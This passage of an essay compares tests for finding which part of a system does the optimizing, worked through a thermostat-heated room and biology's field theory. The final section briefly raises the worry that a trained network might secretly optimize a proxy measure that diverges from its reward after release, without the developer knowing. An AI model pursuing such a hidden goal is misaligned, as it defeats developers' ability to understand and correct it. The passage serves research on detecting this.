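Flint's definition doesn't directly support either judgement, because a target set is a set of the system's own states. A bank balance isn't a state of the liver, so the liver isn't an optimizer for it, as Filan wanted. But the vase's position isn't a state of the robot either, so only the robot and the vase together can be an optimizer for it. If we let Q describe something outside X, the robot qualifies, but the liver may too, because an outcome elsewhere depends on each of them.

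The heated room has the same problem. The phrase "for 20 °C" arguably applies to the whole room, to the air with the valve locked at 1, and to the controller with its setpoint, so adding it doesn't help us choose between them.

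## Finding the responsible part by changing it

We might find which part of the heated room is responsible for keeping it at 20 °C by changing one part, leaving the others alone and seeing what happens to the temperature. Naming the target doesn't show this. However, different ways of changing a part give different answers. As in the worked example, the room rests at 20 °C with a valve opening of 1 when it is 10 °C outside, and its controller opens the valve by another 0.5 for each degree below 20.

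### Adding and replacing

Under Shah's proposal, an object solves a task if adding it turns the surroundings into an optimizing system for the task's target. Whether the controller does this depends on the room. The ordinary room already returns to 20 °C with the valve locked at 1, so the controller doesn't solve the task there. In the room with the heat-producing machines, the temperature runs away when the valve is locked, and adding the controller brings it back to 20 °C, so the controller does solve the task.

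Shah also suggested grading an object's performance by how quickly the system reaches its target and how well it withstands disturbances. By this measure, the controller gets some credit even in the ordinary room, because it cuts the time constant from 10 minutes to 1.6. Flint similarly proposed that when an AI is added to help a person, the AI should change only how quickly or reliably the person and their surroundings reach their target set, not the target set itself.

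*Optimizer*, another page of the Dovetail wiki, describes a test that replaces parts instead of adding them. If two states of the whole system differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to the target, that is good evidence that the region is responsible. The region may stop working if someone moves it or changes its surroundings, and the range of surroundings it tolerates is a measure of its robustness.

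The controller passes this test. If we replace it with a dead one, the valve closes and the room cools to 10 °C. But the pipe also passes, because the room cools to 10 °C if we cut it. Any other part the heating can't work without passes too.

The test can also mislead when parts work only in combination. Suppose an electrician has connected the controller backwards, so the room's temperature keeps moving away from its target. Swapping the wires at the controller fixes the fault. Swapping the wires where the signal enters the valve also fixes it, because the two reversals cancel out. Making both swaps leaves the fault in place. Each repair alone suggests that the fault was in the part repaired, but it was in how the two parts were matched. *Optimizer* raises this kind of case, in which changing any single part produces optimization but changing more than one doesn't, and compares it with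 synergistic information, which is found only in two variables combined.

The test can also miss responsible parts when a system has spares. If the room has two controllers and either can do the job alone, replacing one with a dead unit changes nothing, so the test identifies neither as responsible. One of Flint's readers described a different case, in which an AI might consist of a very large trained model and an interface that consults the model to work out what to do. Together they could solve many tasks that neither could solve alone.

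Testing every combination of parts would deal with all these cases, but even ten parts have 1,023 combinations. The standard way to share out credit in game theory is the Shapley value, which is each part's average contribution when the parts are added in every possible order. Suppose the heating needs a thermometer, a controller, a valve, a pipe and a boiler, and does nothing until all five are in place. Each part comes last in a fifth of the orders, so each gets a fifth of the credit, and the pipe scores as well as the controller.

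### Freezing a part

A gentler experiment is to leave the part in place but stop it from responding. Suppose the outdoor temperature drops from 10 °C to 5 °C. With the valve locked at 1, the room falls to 15 °C. With the valve free, it opens to about 1.42 and the room falls only to 19.17 °C. The valve's response makes the drop in room temperature six times smaller, 0.83 degrees instead of 5.

A series of forum posts turns this comparison into a measure of optimization. It uses three versions of the same world:

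- In $w$, nobody disturbs anything.
- In $x$, someone slightly changes one variable, $n$, and everything responds.
- In $y$, someone makes the same change, but the part $A$ behaves exactly as it did in $w$.

For a later variable $m$, the measure compares how far $x$ and $y$ have moved from $w$:

$$\mathrm{Comp}(A; n, m) = \lim_{x_n \to w_n} \frac{x_m - w_m}{y_m - w_m}, \qquad \mathrm{Op}(A; n, m) = -\log\left|\mathrm{Comp}(A; n, m)\right|.$$

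Here $n$ is the outdoor temperature, $m$ is the room's temperature once it has settled, and $A$ is the valve. The ratio is $-0.83/-5 = 1/6$, so the valve scores $\ln 6$, about 1.79 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The limit is defined for a tiny change, but the room's equations are linear, so a drop of five degrees gives the same ratio.

The score is positive if the part shrinks the disturbance, zero if it makes no difference and negative if it makes things worse. This works better than watching the room recover, which didn't reveal the problem with the weak backwards controller. On the cold day that controller lets the room fall to 10 °C, five degrees lower than with the valve locked, so its score is −0.69. By this measure, Filan's liver also isn't responsible for making money, at least after a theft. If his liver carries on exactly as usual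 while someone steals his wallet, he earns the money back just as before, so the liver scores zero.

The score depends on the disturbance and on when we measure it. After a lasting change in the weather, the score settles at 1.79 nats. After a single blast of cold air, both the free room and the room with the locked valve return to 20 °C, but at different rates, so the score keeps growing, from about 5.3 nats after ten minutes to about 10.6 after twenty.

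The posts also describe a thermostat with limited power, which changes the temperature at a constant full rate unless the room is within a degree of its target. While the heater runs at full power, two rooms at 10 °C and 11 °C warm up equally fast and stay a degree apart, so the thermostat scores zero even though it is working its hardest. The proposed remedy is to add up $1 - \mathrm{Comp}$ over a range of starting temperatures. For a thermostat that can change the temperature by one degree per step, the total after ten steps is about 20 degrees, because in that time it can bring together rooms that started up to ten degrees on either side of the target.

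None of this helps us choose between the parts involved in the control. The table shows what happens on the cold day if someone holds one of them constant.

| What someone holds constant | Room settles at | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| the valve, at 1 | 15 °C | 1.79 |
| the controller's command, at 1 | 15 °C | 1.79 |
| the thermometer's reading, at 20 °C | 15 °C | 1.79 |
| the flow of heat through the pipe | 15 °C | 1.79 |
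| the hands of the clock on the wall | 19.17 °C | 0 |

The scores are equal because the effect of the cold travels round a single loop, from the air to the thermometer, the controller, the valve, the pipe and back to the air. Blocking the loop at any point stops the correction completely. Freezing parts is a good way to find out which ones belong to the loop, and it rules out the clock, but it can't rank the remaining parts.

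### Breaking a part

We may learn more from damaging a part than from merely stopping it. If someone cuts the pipe, the room still settles, though at 10 °C. If someone reverses the controller's sign at full strength, the basin of attraction disappears and the slightest deviation from 20 °C grows. Flint describes a similar change to the robot that brings a ball to the bottom of a valley. Flipping the sign of a few calculations in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

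Cutting a pipe could not do what reversal does. Reversal works only on parts that carry information about the error, so it distinguishes the thermometer, the controller and the signal to the valve from the pipe and the boiler. It doesn't distinguish among those three, because reversing any one of them has the same effect.

The result also depends on how much damage we do. If the controller loses half its strength, the room's temperature falls only slightly further on the cold day, to 18.57 °C instead of 19.17 °C. Reversing the controller destroys the basin only if the reversed controller has more than a fifth of the normal strength.

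Redundancy can make the test pick the wrong part. Suppose the room has three controllers and the valve follows whichever command is in the middle. Switching off or reversing any one controller won't change the temperature, because the other two still send the same command. But cutting the room's only pipe stops the heating, so a tester looking for the part whose damage makes the system fail would pick the pipe instead of the controllers.

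A well-built AI would survive damage in the same way, which is why Flint gave up duality as a sign of AI. He wanted AI systems whose core returns to a working state after damage, and he expected building them to mean moving away from the idea of an agent separate from its world. If he's right, the break test will work less well as the systems improve.

### Moving the target

Changing where the room settles seems more promising, since the setpoint is practically the target written down. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 21 °C, the room settles at 20.83 °C. It stops short of 21 because this controller adds heat in proportion to the remaining error, so a small error must remain to keep the valve further open than before.

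But suppose the valve sticks a little, so that it always opens 0.5 further than the controller commands. The room again settles at 20.83 °C. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise this worry about Flint's essay. They find it unclear how retargetability (which they call redirectability) could identify the part that makes the decisions, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome.

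In a better-controlled room that is no longer true. Engineers often give a controller an *integral term*, a running total of past errors, which here we can call $z$:

$$u = 1 + 0.5(20 - T) + z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = 0.1(20 - T).$$

The total keeps changing as long as there is any error, so the room's temperature can settle only at exactly 20 °C. It settles somewhat more slowly, with a time constant of about 3.2 minutes. The table compares the two controllers, with an outside temperature of 10 °C in every row except the first.

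| Change | Original controller | With integral term |
|---|---|---|
| it is 5 °C outside | 19.17 °C | 20 °C |
| the valve opens 0.5 too far | 20.83 °C | 20 °C |
| the walls leak twice as fast | 18.57 °C | 20 °C |
| someone sets the dial to 21 °C | 20.83 °C | 21 °C |
| the thermometer reads 1 °C too low | 20.83 °C | 21 °C |

With the original controller, every change in the table moves the resting temperature. With the integral term, the controller corrects for changes to the weather, the valve and the walls, so only changes to the dial and the thermometer still move it. An error in subtracting one reading from the other would also move it. The test therefore narrows the responsible part to the place where the controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, a much smaller region than the other tests gave. It can't separate the dial from the thermometer, because the controller uses only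 the difference between their readings.

The result also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Suppose a tenant who likes 20 °C adjusts the thermostat's dial whenever her own thermometer shows a different temperature. If she is part of the system, neither a change to the dial nor a fault in the thermostat's thermometer has a lasting effect, but a change to her preferred temperature or her thermometer does. The test finds the quantities inside the boundary that nothing else there corrects.

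*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* formally defines retargetability. A pattern is retargetable for a list of possible goals if, for each goal, some small change produces a pattern that achieves that goal in every context in the same set. One example is a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting gliders and can be rotated to fire into any chosen quarter of the board. By this standard, the dial in the original room isn't a very good way to change the goal. Set to 21, it gives 20.83 °C when it is 10 °C outside and 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, whereas with the integral term it gives 21 °C in both cases.

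Krakovna and Kumar also suspect that retargetability conflicts with robustness, because the surroundings may make the small change that retargets the system. A Turing machine (a simple general-purpose computer) built from live cells will calculate something different if its input changes, so it isn't robust to surroundings that alter the input. The heated room has the same weakness, since a child can turn the dial, but the room with its valve locked avoids it because it has no dial.

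### When two targets conflict

In steady mild weather, the room returns to a temperature of 20 °C and a valve opening of 1. An observer can't tell which is the target and which is a by-product until something, such as cold weather, makes it impossible to have both. At 5 °C outside, a room temperature of 20 °C requires an opening of 1.5, while an opening of 1 gives 15 °C.

With the integral term, temperature has clear priority: the valve leaves its old position, settles at 1.5 and keeps the room at 20 °C. The original controller produces a compromise that still strongly favours temperature, with an opening of 1.42 and a temperature of 19.17 °C. Similarly, when a person is in the cold, blood vessels in the hands narrow and the fingers cool, while the temperature of the internal organs hardly changes.

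The valve still does its own task in the cold, since its positioner makes the opening match the command. The controller keeps the room warm by changing that command, so the valve's target is a means of reaching the room's target.

Kenton and colleagues have a test for this relation in agents. To tell whether an agent values something for itself or only for what it leads to, we cut off that thing's further effects and see whether the agent still adapts to changes in it. A rough version works for the room. Suppose the valve opens 0.5 further than it should. With the integral term, the controller eventually lowers its command by 0.5. If someone has closed the pipe, the extra opening no longer affects the air, and the controller behaves exactly as it would with a perfect valve. The controller therefore responds to the valve's position only through its effect on the temperature. The positioner,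 by contrast, turns a twisted valve back whether or not hot water flows through it.

This gives a sensible answer for the two levels of the room, but it has limits. Suppose the valve physically can't open beyond 1.2. On the cold day it stops there, and the room stays at 17 °C. The valve's limit takes precedence in this conflict, but we wouldn't call an opening of 1.2 the purpose of the heating. A safety cut-out on a boiler is harder to classify, because someone designed it to keep the water from overheating even if the room goes cold. A ranking from one conflict may also not hold in another, and even a perfect ranking of the targets wouldn't identify which part pursues the top one.

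### Whether the part would adapt

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example to contrast the rock with an agent, which they define as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The valve locked at 1 is like the rock, since its opening is exactly right when it is 10 °C outside but stays the same in any weather.

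The main illustration is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and otherwise on the left. Trying to go right gets the cheese 70% of the time, because $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and trying to go left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the change will switch. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would have no reason to adapt to the ice.

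To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues distinguish *object-level* variables, such as the mouse's move, from *mechanism* variables, which specify how each object-level variable depends on the others. The slipperiness of the ice is a mechanism, and so is the mouse's policy. The experimenter varies one mechanism at a time, with the others fixed, and records which mechanisms respond. A variable counts as a decision if it meets two conditions:

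1. Its policy responds to a change in the mechanism of some other variable, even after the experimenter has cut off that other variable's further effects.
2. The response disappears if the experimenter cuts off the effects of the decision itself.

The other variable in the first condition is then something the agent wants for its own sake, like the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat. Suppose someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps operating as before, and in the worked example the temperature goes out of control, so the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.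 The trained policy usually stays fixed, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

So nothing in the room is responsible for the 20 °C, though the designers are if we count them as a part. Kenton and colleagues think this result is important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Filan similarly credits the bottle lid's designer rather than the lid.

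The integral term makes the verdict on the thermostat less clear. Suppose limescale in the pipe halves the heat that each opening of the valve delivers. The running total rises by 1, the valve settles at 2 and the room returns to 20 °C. The controller now gives a different command at the same temperature, because its actions have a weaker effect. This looks like a change of policy unless we class the running total as an object-level variable, in which case the policy is the formula that uses the total, and the formula hasn't changed.

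Even if the total counts as part of the policy, the controller meets only the first condition. If someone jams the valve at 1, the commands have no effect, so the policy should stop responding to the weather. But the total still stays constant when it is 10 °C outside and climbs by 0.5 per minute when it is 5 °C, which engineers call windup. A designer who knew the valve was jammed, by contrast, wouldn't adjust the controller for the climate.

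### One agent or two

Like the boundaries in the earlier sections, the agents this method identifies depend on the choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues show this with a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the method identifies the blueprint as a decision made to get correct readings. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. If it instead leaves out the correctness of the readings, the goal becomes a particular kind of thermometer. All three descriptions are reasonable, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their categories are relative to a frame.

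A learning system with an *actor* and a *critic* is a more interesting case of wholes and parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to pick an action. In the model that Kenton and colleagues use, the actor's only goal is to follow the critic's estimates, and the critic's only goal is to make its estimates match the actual reward. Their method correctly finds two agents with different goals. In a coarser model that leaves out the critic, it finds a single agent whose goal is the reward.

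Kenton and colleagues think that the actor and the critic together are plainly trying to influence both the environment and the reward. An incentive analysis that treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence either. The goal of the whole system differs from the goal of each part, so someone trying to predict what the system will do could miss its goal by examining the parts one by one.

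The method can also merge parts that should stay separate. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope to correct it in later work.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

The criterion in *Discovering Agents* requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand and gives only a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticize both features and propose a graded measure, in which a variable is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimizes a given utility function.

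To make the prediction, they consider every level of success that the system could achieve, and for each level take the most random policy that achieves it. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour. For a single decision $D$ with $k$ options, made on the basis of information $s$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi'(D \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right],$$

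where $\pi'$ ranges over those policies and the average is over what the system actually does. The second term subtracts the accuracy of a random guess. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

Suppose a thermostat can tell only whether the room is too cold or too warm, and can only turn the heating on or off. If it always makes the right choice, it scores 0.69. A variable that can't affect the temperature, such as the time on the wall clock, scores zero.

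A thermostat that always makes the wrong choice also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues point out this property and mention that putting a minus sign on the scores of systems that do worse than chance would remove it.

A thermostat with its switch stuck on is a more serious problem. If the room is too cold half the time, the thermostat correctly scores zero. But in a long cold spell, when the room is too cold 90% of the time, it makes the right choice 90% of the time and scores 0.37, more than half the maximum, even though it responds to nothing. Kenton and colleagues designed their test to exclude this sort of accidental success. The new measure gives some credit for it because the score depends on what a system does, not on what it would do if its actions had other effects.

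The measure doesn't distinguish between the parts of the control loop either. If the thermometer is accurate and the valve always moves as commanded, then the reading, the command and the valve's position each score 0.69 when we treat it as the decision. The freezing test produced the same tie, for much the same reason.

Later work still requires choosing a boundary first. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the agent and its environment as two interacting subsystems that an observer has specified, and uses randomized interventions to measure how each affects the other. It looks for agency in how selective, lasting and well organized this exchange is, not in interaction alone. Requiring influence in both directions would rule out the locked valve, which affects the air but doesn't respond to it, and a wall thermometer that nobody reads,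 which responds to the air but doesn't affect it. The working valve and the controller would both remain candidates.

The six kinds of test give these results for the heated room:

| Test | What it picks out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| add or replace a part | everything the heating needs, including the pipe | misleading when parts have spares or work only in combination |
| freeze a part | every part of the control loop, with equal scores | can't rank the parts of the loop |
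| break a part | the controller if it has no spare, and the pipe | favours whatever is fragile |
| move the target | the setpoint and the thermometer, if there is an integral term | with the original controller, almost anything moves the target |
| make two targets conflict | the temperature, ahead of the valve's position | ranks targets and not parts |
| see whether the part adapts | the thermostat together with its designers | depends on the choice and labelling of variables |

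## Guidance from the surroundings: field theory in biology

Cutting the pipe, freezing the valve and turning the dial are all ways of looking inside the heated room for whatever keeps it at 20 °C. Flint's definition describes much the same behaviour that philosophers call goal-directedness or teleology. One theory in the philosophy of biology, field theory, holds that the direction comes from the surroundings of the goal-directed thing.

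### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel in 1979 picked out goal-directed behaviour by two features. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, define both in terms of a trajectory towards a goal:

- **Persistence** is returning to the trajectory after a deviation.
- **Plasticity** is finding such a trajectory from many different starting points.

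Plasticity corresponds to a broad basin of attraction, and persistence to recovery from a perturbation. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) contrast a thrown ball with a bacterium swimming towards food. A ball deflected by a gust of wind doesn't return to its old path. The bacterium constantly goes off course, partly because its steering is imprecise, but on average still gets closer to the food.

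The match with Flint's terms isn't exact, because Flint asks only that a system reach its target set, by whatever route. One of Babcock and McShea's favourite examples shows the difference. A dung beetle rolls its ball away from the dung pile before other beetles can steal it, using light from the sky to keep a straight line. If someone moves the beetle a metre to the left and it resumes the same heading, it will travel parallel to its old path without returning to it. It still gets away from the pile just as well, so the target set seems a better standard here than the trajectory.

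### An entity inside a field

In 2012 Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, proposed that all goal-directed systems have the same physical arrangement. A small entity moves or changes within a larger structure, which directs it in a general way without fixing its exact path. He and Gunnar Babcock call the larger structure a *field* and the proposal *field theory*. The theory is meant to explain how a thing can seem drawn towards a future state although no cause runs backwards in time. Its explanation is that the field is big enough to direct the entity wherever it starts or strays.

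McShea's web page *Teleology* gives the example of a homing torpedo. The target ship makes noise, which spreads through the water in all directions, and the torpedo turns towards the sound. If a current pushes the torpedo off course, the sound reaches it from a new direction and it turns again. The torpedo can start from anywhere within range of the noise.

The bacterium *E. coli* does something similar in a food gradient, a region where the concentration of food rises in one direction. It alternates between straight runs and random tumbles, and its runs are longer where there is more food. Cells in an embryo also respond to gradients, but they make these gradients themselves. Each cell secretes a little of some regulatory substance, and together the secretions form a gradient across much of the embryo, known as a morphogenetic field. In a young fruit fly, such gradients guide how the body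 divides into segments and where the head and limbs form.

Fields don't have to resemble those of physics. The sloping bank of a lake counts as one because it directs rainwater into the lake. Babcock and McShea also describe a "mosquito field" in the Alaskan Arctic, where the summer's mosquitoes together weigh about 44,000 tonnes and can take 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou. Caribou herds move towards places with fewer mosquitoes, much as a cell moves along a chemical gradient, though no single mosquito directs a herd.

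McShea also includes thermostats, where the entity is the air in the house and the structure around it is the house with its windows, heating and thermostat. He grants that when the states aren't positions in space, physical nesting is an easy way to get this kind of direction but not the only one. The square-root program would then qualify, with the estimate as the entity and the loop as the structure that directs it. This makes the theory very permissive, since almost anything extended that reliably affects something within it can be a field. Babcock and McShea reply that the concept of a mechanism is no less permissive, which is true but doesn't make either concept more informative.

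### Why some freedom is necessary

McShea explains the causal relation with a helium balloon hanging in a room. When someone moves the balloon three centimetres to the left, a given helium atom may happen to move right, but over a longer time its average position shifts three centimetres to the left. McShea calls the part of the atom's movement that comes from the balloon *upper direction* and the part that comes from local collisions *free*. He doesn't think the atom has a goal.

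McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argues that goal-directedness arises when upper direction and freedom are in balance. An entity needs freedom to wander off, because otherwise it would have no errors to recover from, and it needs upper direction to come back.

A constructed example shows what the balance amounts to. A bacterium on a long line starts 50 steps from some food. Each step takes it towards the food with probability $p$ and away from it otherwise, so on average it gets $2p - 1$ steps closer each time and the journey takes

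$$\frac{50}{2p - 1}$$

steps. With $p$ at 0.5 it has no tendency to go either way. With $p$ at 0.6 it needs 250 steps on average, of which 100 are in the wrong direction. With $p$ at 1 it needs exactly 50.

McShea's balance is at $p = 0.6$. But the bacterium with $p = 1$ would also recover if someone pushed it back ten steps, and it would take ten steps to do so, while the one with $p = 0.6$ would take 50 on average. The bacterium with $p = 1$ can start anywhere on the line too, and by Flint's definition it is the better optimizing system of the two. The freedom that matters is therefore the possibility of being knocked off course, whether by the entity's own errors or by an outside push. Its own errors only make persistence easier to observe.

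### The captain and the ship

Some systems seem to contradict the theory, which requires the directing structure to contain the entity it directs and to be more stable than that entity. A captain, for example, is a small thing inside the ship he steers. McShea replies that whether such a case fits the theory depends on which entity we treat as goal-directed.

If the entity in question is the captain, the relevant behavior is his movement on board. He walks from his cabin to the bridge, takes another stairway if a hatch is shut, and would also reach the bridge if he started from the galley. The stable structure of the ship around him makes this possible, and McShea observes that it does the same for a rat. The captain's ability to steer doesn't matter here, because turning the ship doesn't change the layout of its corridors.

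If the system is the whole ship, including the captain, its behavior is a voyage in which the ship still reaches port after a storm drives it off course. The larger structure is now the Earth's magnetic field, or the field of satellite signals that the captain uses to navigate. Either field is also stable, because nothing on board can alter it. The captain is now a component of the ship, and McShea compares him to the DNA in a cell, which is also to some degree a control system inside the thing it controls.

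| Entity chosen | What changes | Possible target | Structure that directs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the captain | his position on board | the bridge | the ship |
| the ship with its captain | its position at sea | a port | the Earth's magnetic field or satellite signals |

The two rows are compatible because they describe different variables. This is close to Filan's view that we should call something an optimizer only relative to a named target. McShea names the entity instead, but the choice of entity limits which targets make sense. For example, the ship's bridge can be a target for the captain's movements but not for the ship's own.

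Babcock and McShea apply the same idea to any goal-directed system. They describe three levels, with the entity in the middle, the field above it and the entity's internal mechanisms below. A cell, for example, is part of the mechanism of a tissue and is also a field for the organelles inside it.

Most people would ask whether the captain is responsible for getting the ship to port, which neither row covers. We can apply the test of moving the target. Suppose the ship's owners radio him to sail to Lisbon instead of Cádiz. The ship's target changes, but the satellite signals don't, and every other ship in the area receives the same ones. Then suppose someone broadcasts false signals that make the ship appear two kilometres north of its true position. If the captain relies on them completely, he will stop two kilometres south of the port.

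So the signals and the captain's orders can each change where the ship ends up. The signals are like the thermometer reading in the heated room, and the port in the captain's orders is like the dial, which McShea's second row leaves out.

The magnetic field contributes even less than the satellites, because a compass gives a heading but not a position. If a current carries the ship 20 kilometres sideways and the captain holds the same heading, he stays 20 kilometres off his route. The voyage can have persistence, in the sense of returning to a trajectory, only if he also has a chart and a way to fix his position.

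### Control from within

In field theory, direction always comes from outside the entity being guided. Babcock and McShea argue in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) that this still leaves room for agents that direct themselves, because the field may be inside the organism. A morphogenetic field, for example, is outside the cells it guides but inside the embryo.

They then use two swimmers to distinguish agency from goal-directedness. A rip current carries the first away from the shore however hard she swims, while the second swims out to escape some noisy children. Babcock and McShea count both movements as goal-directed. But the second swimmer's movement comes from large patterns of activity in her own brain, such as a wish for quiet, which direct the smaller centres that control her muscles. She acts as an agent to the extent that the fields guiding her are her own. A rock falling down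 a well is like the first swimmer, with a minimal goal and practically no agency.

They adopt a definition of "control" that the philosopher Daniel Dennett attributes to B. F. Skinner: $A$ controls $B$ if and only if changes in $A$ reliably show up as changes in $B$. If physics is deterministic, someone who throws dice determines how they land but doesn't control it.

This definition gives sensible results for the heated room, where the better the thermostat works, the less the weather controls the temperature. Babcock and McShea's rule of thumb is to judge a system's degree of agency by the number and depth of nested levels inside it. That rule works less well here, because locking the valve leaves all the levels in place.

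Their view also implies that a bacterium gains agency when it leaves a food gradient and swims aimlessly, because nothing outside is directing it anymore. The same goes for a beetle that can no longer see the sky. Many people will find this odd, but Babcock and McShea welcome it. They argue that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency, giving some up to use what their surroundings offer. The bacterium outside the gradient, for example, eventually starves. Agency in their sense therefore can't be a test for optimizers, because the bacterium's agency goes up just when its position no longer has a target set.

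The measure also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Babcock and McShea accept that an ant colony may be the agent in many behaviours, with each ant mainly a part of it. A scent trail that guides an ant to food is then external control relative to the ant but internal control relative to the colony. They think this is harmless because agency comes in degrees, but a change in what counts as inside the agent is not a difference of degree.

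*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026) is stricter about parts. It counts something as a poor candidate for goal-directedness if it can maintain itself and reproduce only in a specific arrangement within a larger unit. Treating the whole's goal as the part's is a form of the "metonymic fallacy", mistaking a part for the whole. This is a good warning about Filan's liver and his bank balance, but a part can depend on the whole and still have a target of its own, as the liver does when it regrows.

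### Terminal and targeted processes

In *Living systems are targeted*, García-Valdecasas (2025) objects that field theory counts too many physical processes as goal-directed. He uses a distinction that he and Terrence Deacon had drawn in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*. A *terminal* process runs spontaneously to an extreme value of some variable, where no further change in that direction is possible. For example, an object thrown into the air falls and comes to rest, sugar disperses evenly through a cup of tea, and frozen food left on a table warms to room temperature.

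A *targeted* process uses such tendencies to stay away from equilibrium. Living systems do this when they use the flow of energy around them to resist decay and maintain their organization. They also generate their own sources of guidance, so they are directed towards themselves as well as towards things in external fields. García-Valdecasas thinks field theory can't account for this, because it treats every system like an artefact, as a by-product of the fields it is in.

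A dish of water with a lump of sugar and a bacterium in it contains both kinds of process. The sugar spreads until its concentration is the same everywhere, wherever the lump starts and even if someone adds more halfway through. The bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of sugar, which it uses to stay alive. Both processes are persistent and plastic, so those two features don't distinguish them. Neither does Flint's definition, which also includes the ball in the valley and the metal bar.

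Babcock and McShea had addressed part of the objection before it appeared. In the 2024 chapter, they hoped that locating guiding fields inside organisms would answer several critics, including Deacon and García-Valdecasas. In their embryo example, the cells produce the gradients that guide them. McShea and Babcock also accept that organisms maintain and regenerate themselves, but they don't think goal-directedness requires it. A hurricane isn't alive, yet it develops an eye and an eye wall that help keep the storm going. They place all these cases on a continuous scale, with the ball in a bowl at the bottom because it has only one level of nesting. They add that anyone who confines goals to living things must explain why goals would have appeared exactly when life did.

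These replies address the complaint about where guidance comes from better than the complaint about ends. Adding levels of nesting doesn't turn a terminal process into a targeted one. For example, a flask of warm water in a bucket in a cold cellar is a system with several levels, but the whole system just cools to the cellar's temperature.

The heated room is also a difficult case for García-Valdecasas, because it has only one of the two features of a targeted system. It is away from equilibrium, since burning fuel keeps it ten degrees warmer than the air outside, but it doesn't build its own thermostat or boiler. His distinction probably works best as an addition to field theory, which is how he presents it.

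### Optimizer, part or condition

According to Babcock and McShea, an entity needs its internal mechanisms, but only the field directs it. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers fitted dung beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky. These beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines.

This removal test shows only that the beetle needs the sky, just as it needs its legs. Babcock and McShea themselves say that a field is necessary but not sufficient, since most things inside the Milky Way are not guided by it.

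The stronger claim, that direction comes from the field alone, seems wrong, because the target also depends on how the entity responds to the field. The stars look the same whichever side of the beetle the dung pile is on, so the beetle must retain a heading relative to them, and two beetles can leave in opposite directions under the same sky. Caribou move down the mosquito gradient, but a bird that eats mosquitoes would benefit from flying up it. A torpedo with its steering wired backwards turns away from the ship, even though the sound is the same.

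Freezing the field is a clearer test than removing it. Turning the beetle off its heading doesn't affect the sky, so the sky is outside the control loop. Holding the sky fixed therefore makes no difference, and it scores zero on the measure that gave the valve 1.79 nats. The beetle's *view* of the sky is in the loop because it changes when the beetle turns, and holding that view fixed would stop the beetle from correcting its heading.

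For the beetle, the field is a condition that supplies a reference direction. The torpedo's field also locates the target, because the sound comes from the ship. If the ship moves, the point the torpedo steers toward moves with it. Flint requires a closed system, which would put the ship, the water and the sound inside the boundary and make the field part of the optimizing system, even though the field doesn't correct the torpedo's errors. A ball in a bowl contributes little besides its weight and its ability to roll, while the bowl and gravity determine the rest of its motion.

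Fields inside an organism are better candidates for the optimizer. Babcock and McShea cite the biologist Michael Levin's experiments on flatworms. After cutting off a worm's head and tail, he altered the electrical state of the remaining body, and the worm grew a head at each end. When he cut both heads off, it grew two heads again, although its genes hadn't changed. This is retargeting, because the worm still repaired itself reliably but to a different form. By that test, the bioelectric field holds the target, as a dial does. Unlike the sky, the field also depends on the cells it guides, so it can be part of the loop that corrects them.

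*Mind Everywhere* (2026) argues that theories based on fields, like those based on genetic programs or adaptation, can't adequately explain the results of experiments on cells connected by bioelectric networks. It defends an account in mental terms instead. The two-headed worm doesn't seem to require a mental explanation. It shows that a body can store a target and return to it, which a thermostat with a dial can also do.

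## Looking for search and planning inside AI systems

The two-headed flatworm and the thermostat can each store a target, but neither compares possible futures before it acts. Some researchers think this comparison is what makes something an optimizer, so they look for a part that carries it out, whatever the system around it does.

### Optimization as a kind of computation

Filan's argument about the liver came from a worry about neural networks trained to choose actions that earn a high reward. Without the developer's knowledge, such a network might itself optimize, picking actions that score well on a measure that happened to match the reward during training. After release, actions that score well on that measure might no longer earn a high reward. Filan wanted a definition that people could check by reading the program, because one reason to have a definition is to avoid running programs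 like this. Flint's test doesn't meet that need because it requires running the system to see whether it recovers from a push.

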